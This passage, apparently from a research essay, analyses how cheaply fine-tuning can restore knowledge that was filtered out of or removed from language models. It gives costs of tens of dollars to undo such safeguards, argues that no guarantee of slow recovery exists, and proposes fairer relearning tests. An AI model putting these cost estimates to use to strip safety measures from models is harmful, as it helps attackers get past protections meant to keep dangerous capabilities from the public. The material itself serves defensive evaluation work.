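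The two smallest models recovered before the first measurement. At 650 million parameters, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations), and at 3 billion it took 14 to 24. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly a billion tokens, far more than one training step uses, but that much computing time costs $47 to $79 at current prices.

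Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They take the reported 17 hours on two graphics cards as the total for four fine-tuning runs, which gives about $50 per run. If each run took 17 hours, each would cost $170 at the same prices. "Reversing" is also too strong, because the filtered models were still behind when those runs ended. Even so, the estimate makes the dispute over steps look less important, because several thousand steps on a model of this size are cheap for someone who already has suitable data.

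### What a guarantee would have to constrain

To promise slow recovery, a developer would need a limit on how much progress an attacker can make at each step. Suppose that no step could ever reduce the loss by more than a fraction $r$. After $t$ steps the loss would still be at least $(1-r)^t$ times its starting value $\mathcal{L}_0$, so reaching a threshold $\epsilon$ would take at least

$$t\ge\frac{\log(\mathcal{L}_0/\epsilon)}{-\log(1-r)}$$

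steps. If $r$ were 1%, reducing the loss from 2 to 0.5 would take at least 138.

Nobody knows how to establish a limit that would guarantee slow recovery for a language model. It would have to hold at every point an attack might pass through, and the model's features change during training, so a measurement at release isn't enough. It would also have to cover every optimiser and learning rate the attacker might choose, and every way of rewriting the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues do prove a bound on recovery time, but it is an upper bound, giving conditions under which an attacker is sure to succeed within a certain number of steps.

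Deliberately making the weights hard to train doesn't guarantee slow recovery either. Rosati and colleagues showed in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* that an attacker can undo this with resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size.

A fairer relearning test is a more achievable goal. Researchers could tune the attack separately for each model and put as much effort into speeding up learning in the unfiltered or never-trained model as in the one they are testing. They could also use natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions instead of how far it moves the weights. In the two-weight example, small enough steps of this kind would change both copies' outputs by the same amount. Rosati and colleagues leave open what such methods would show about recovery in real models.
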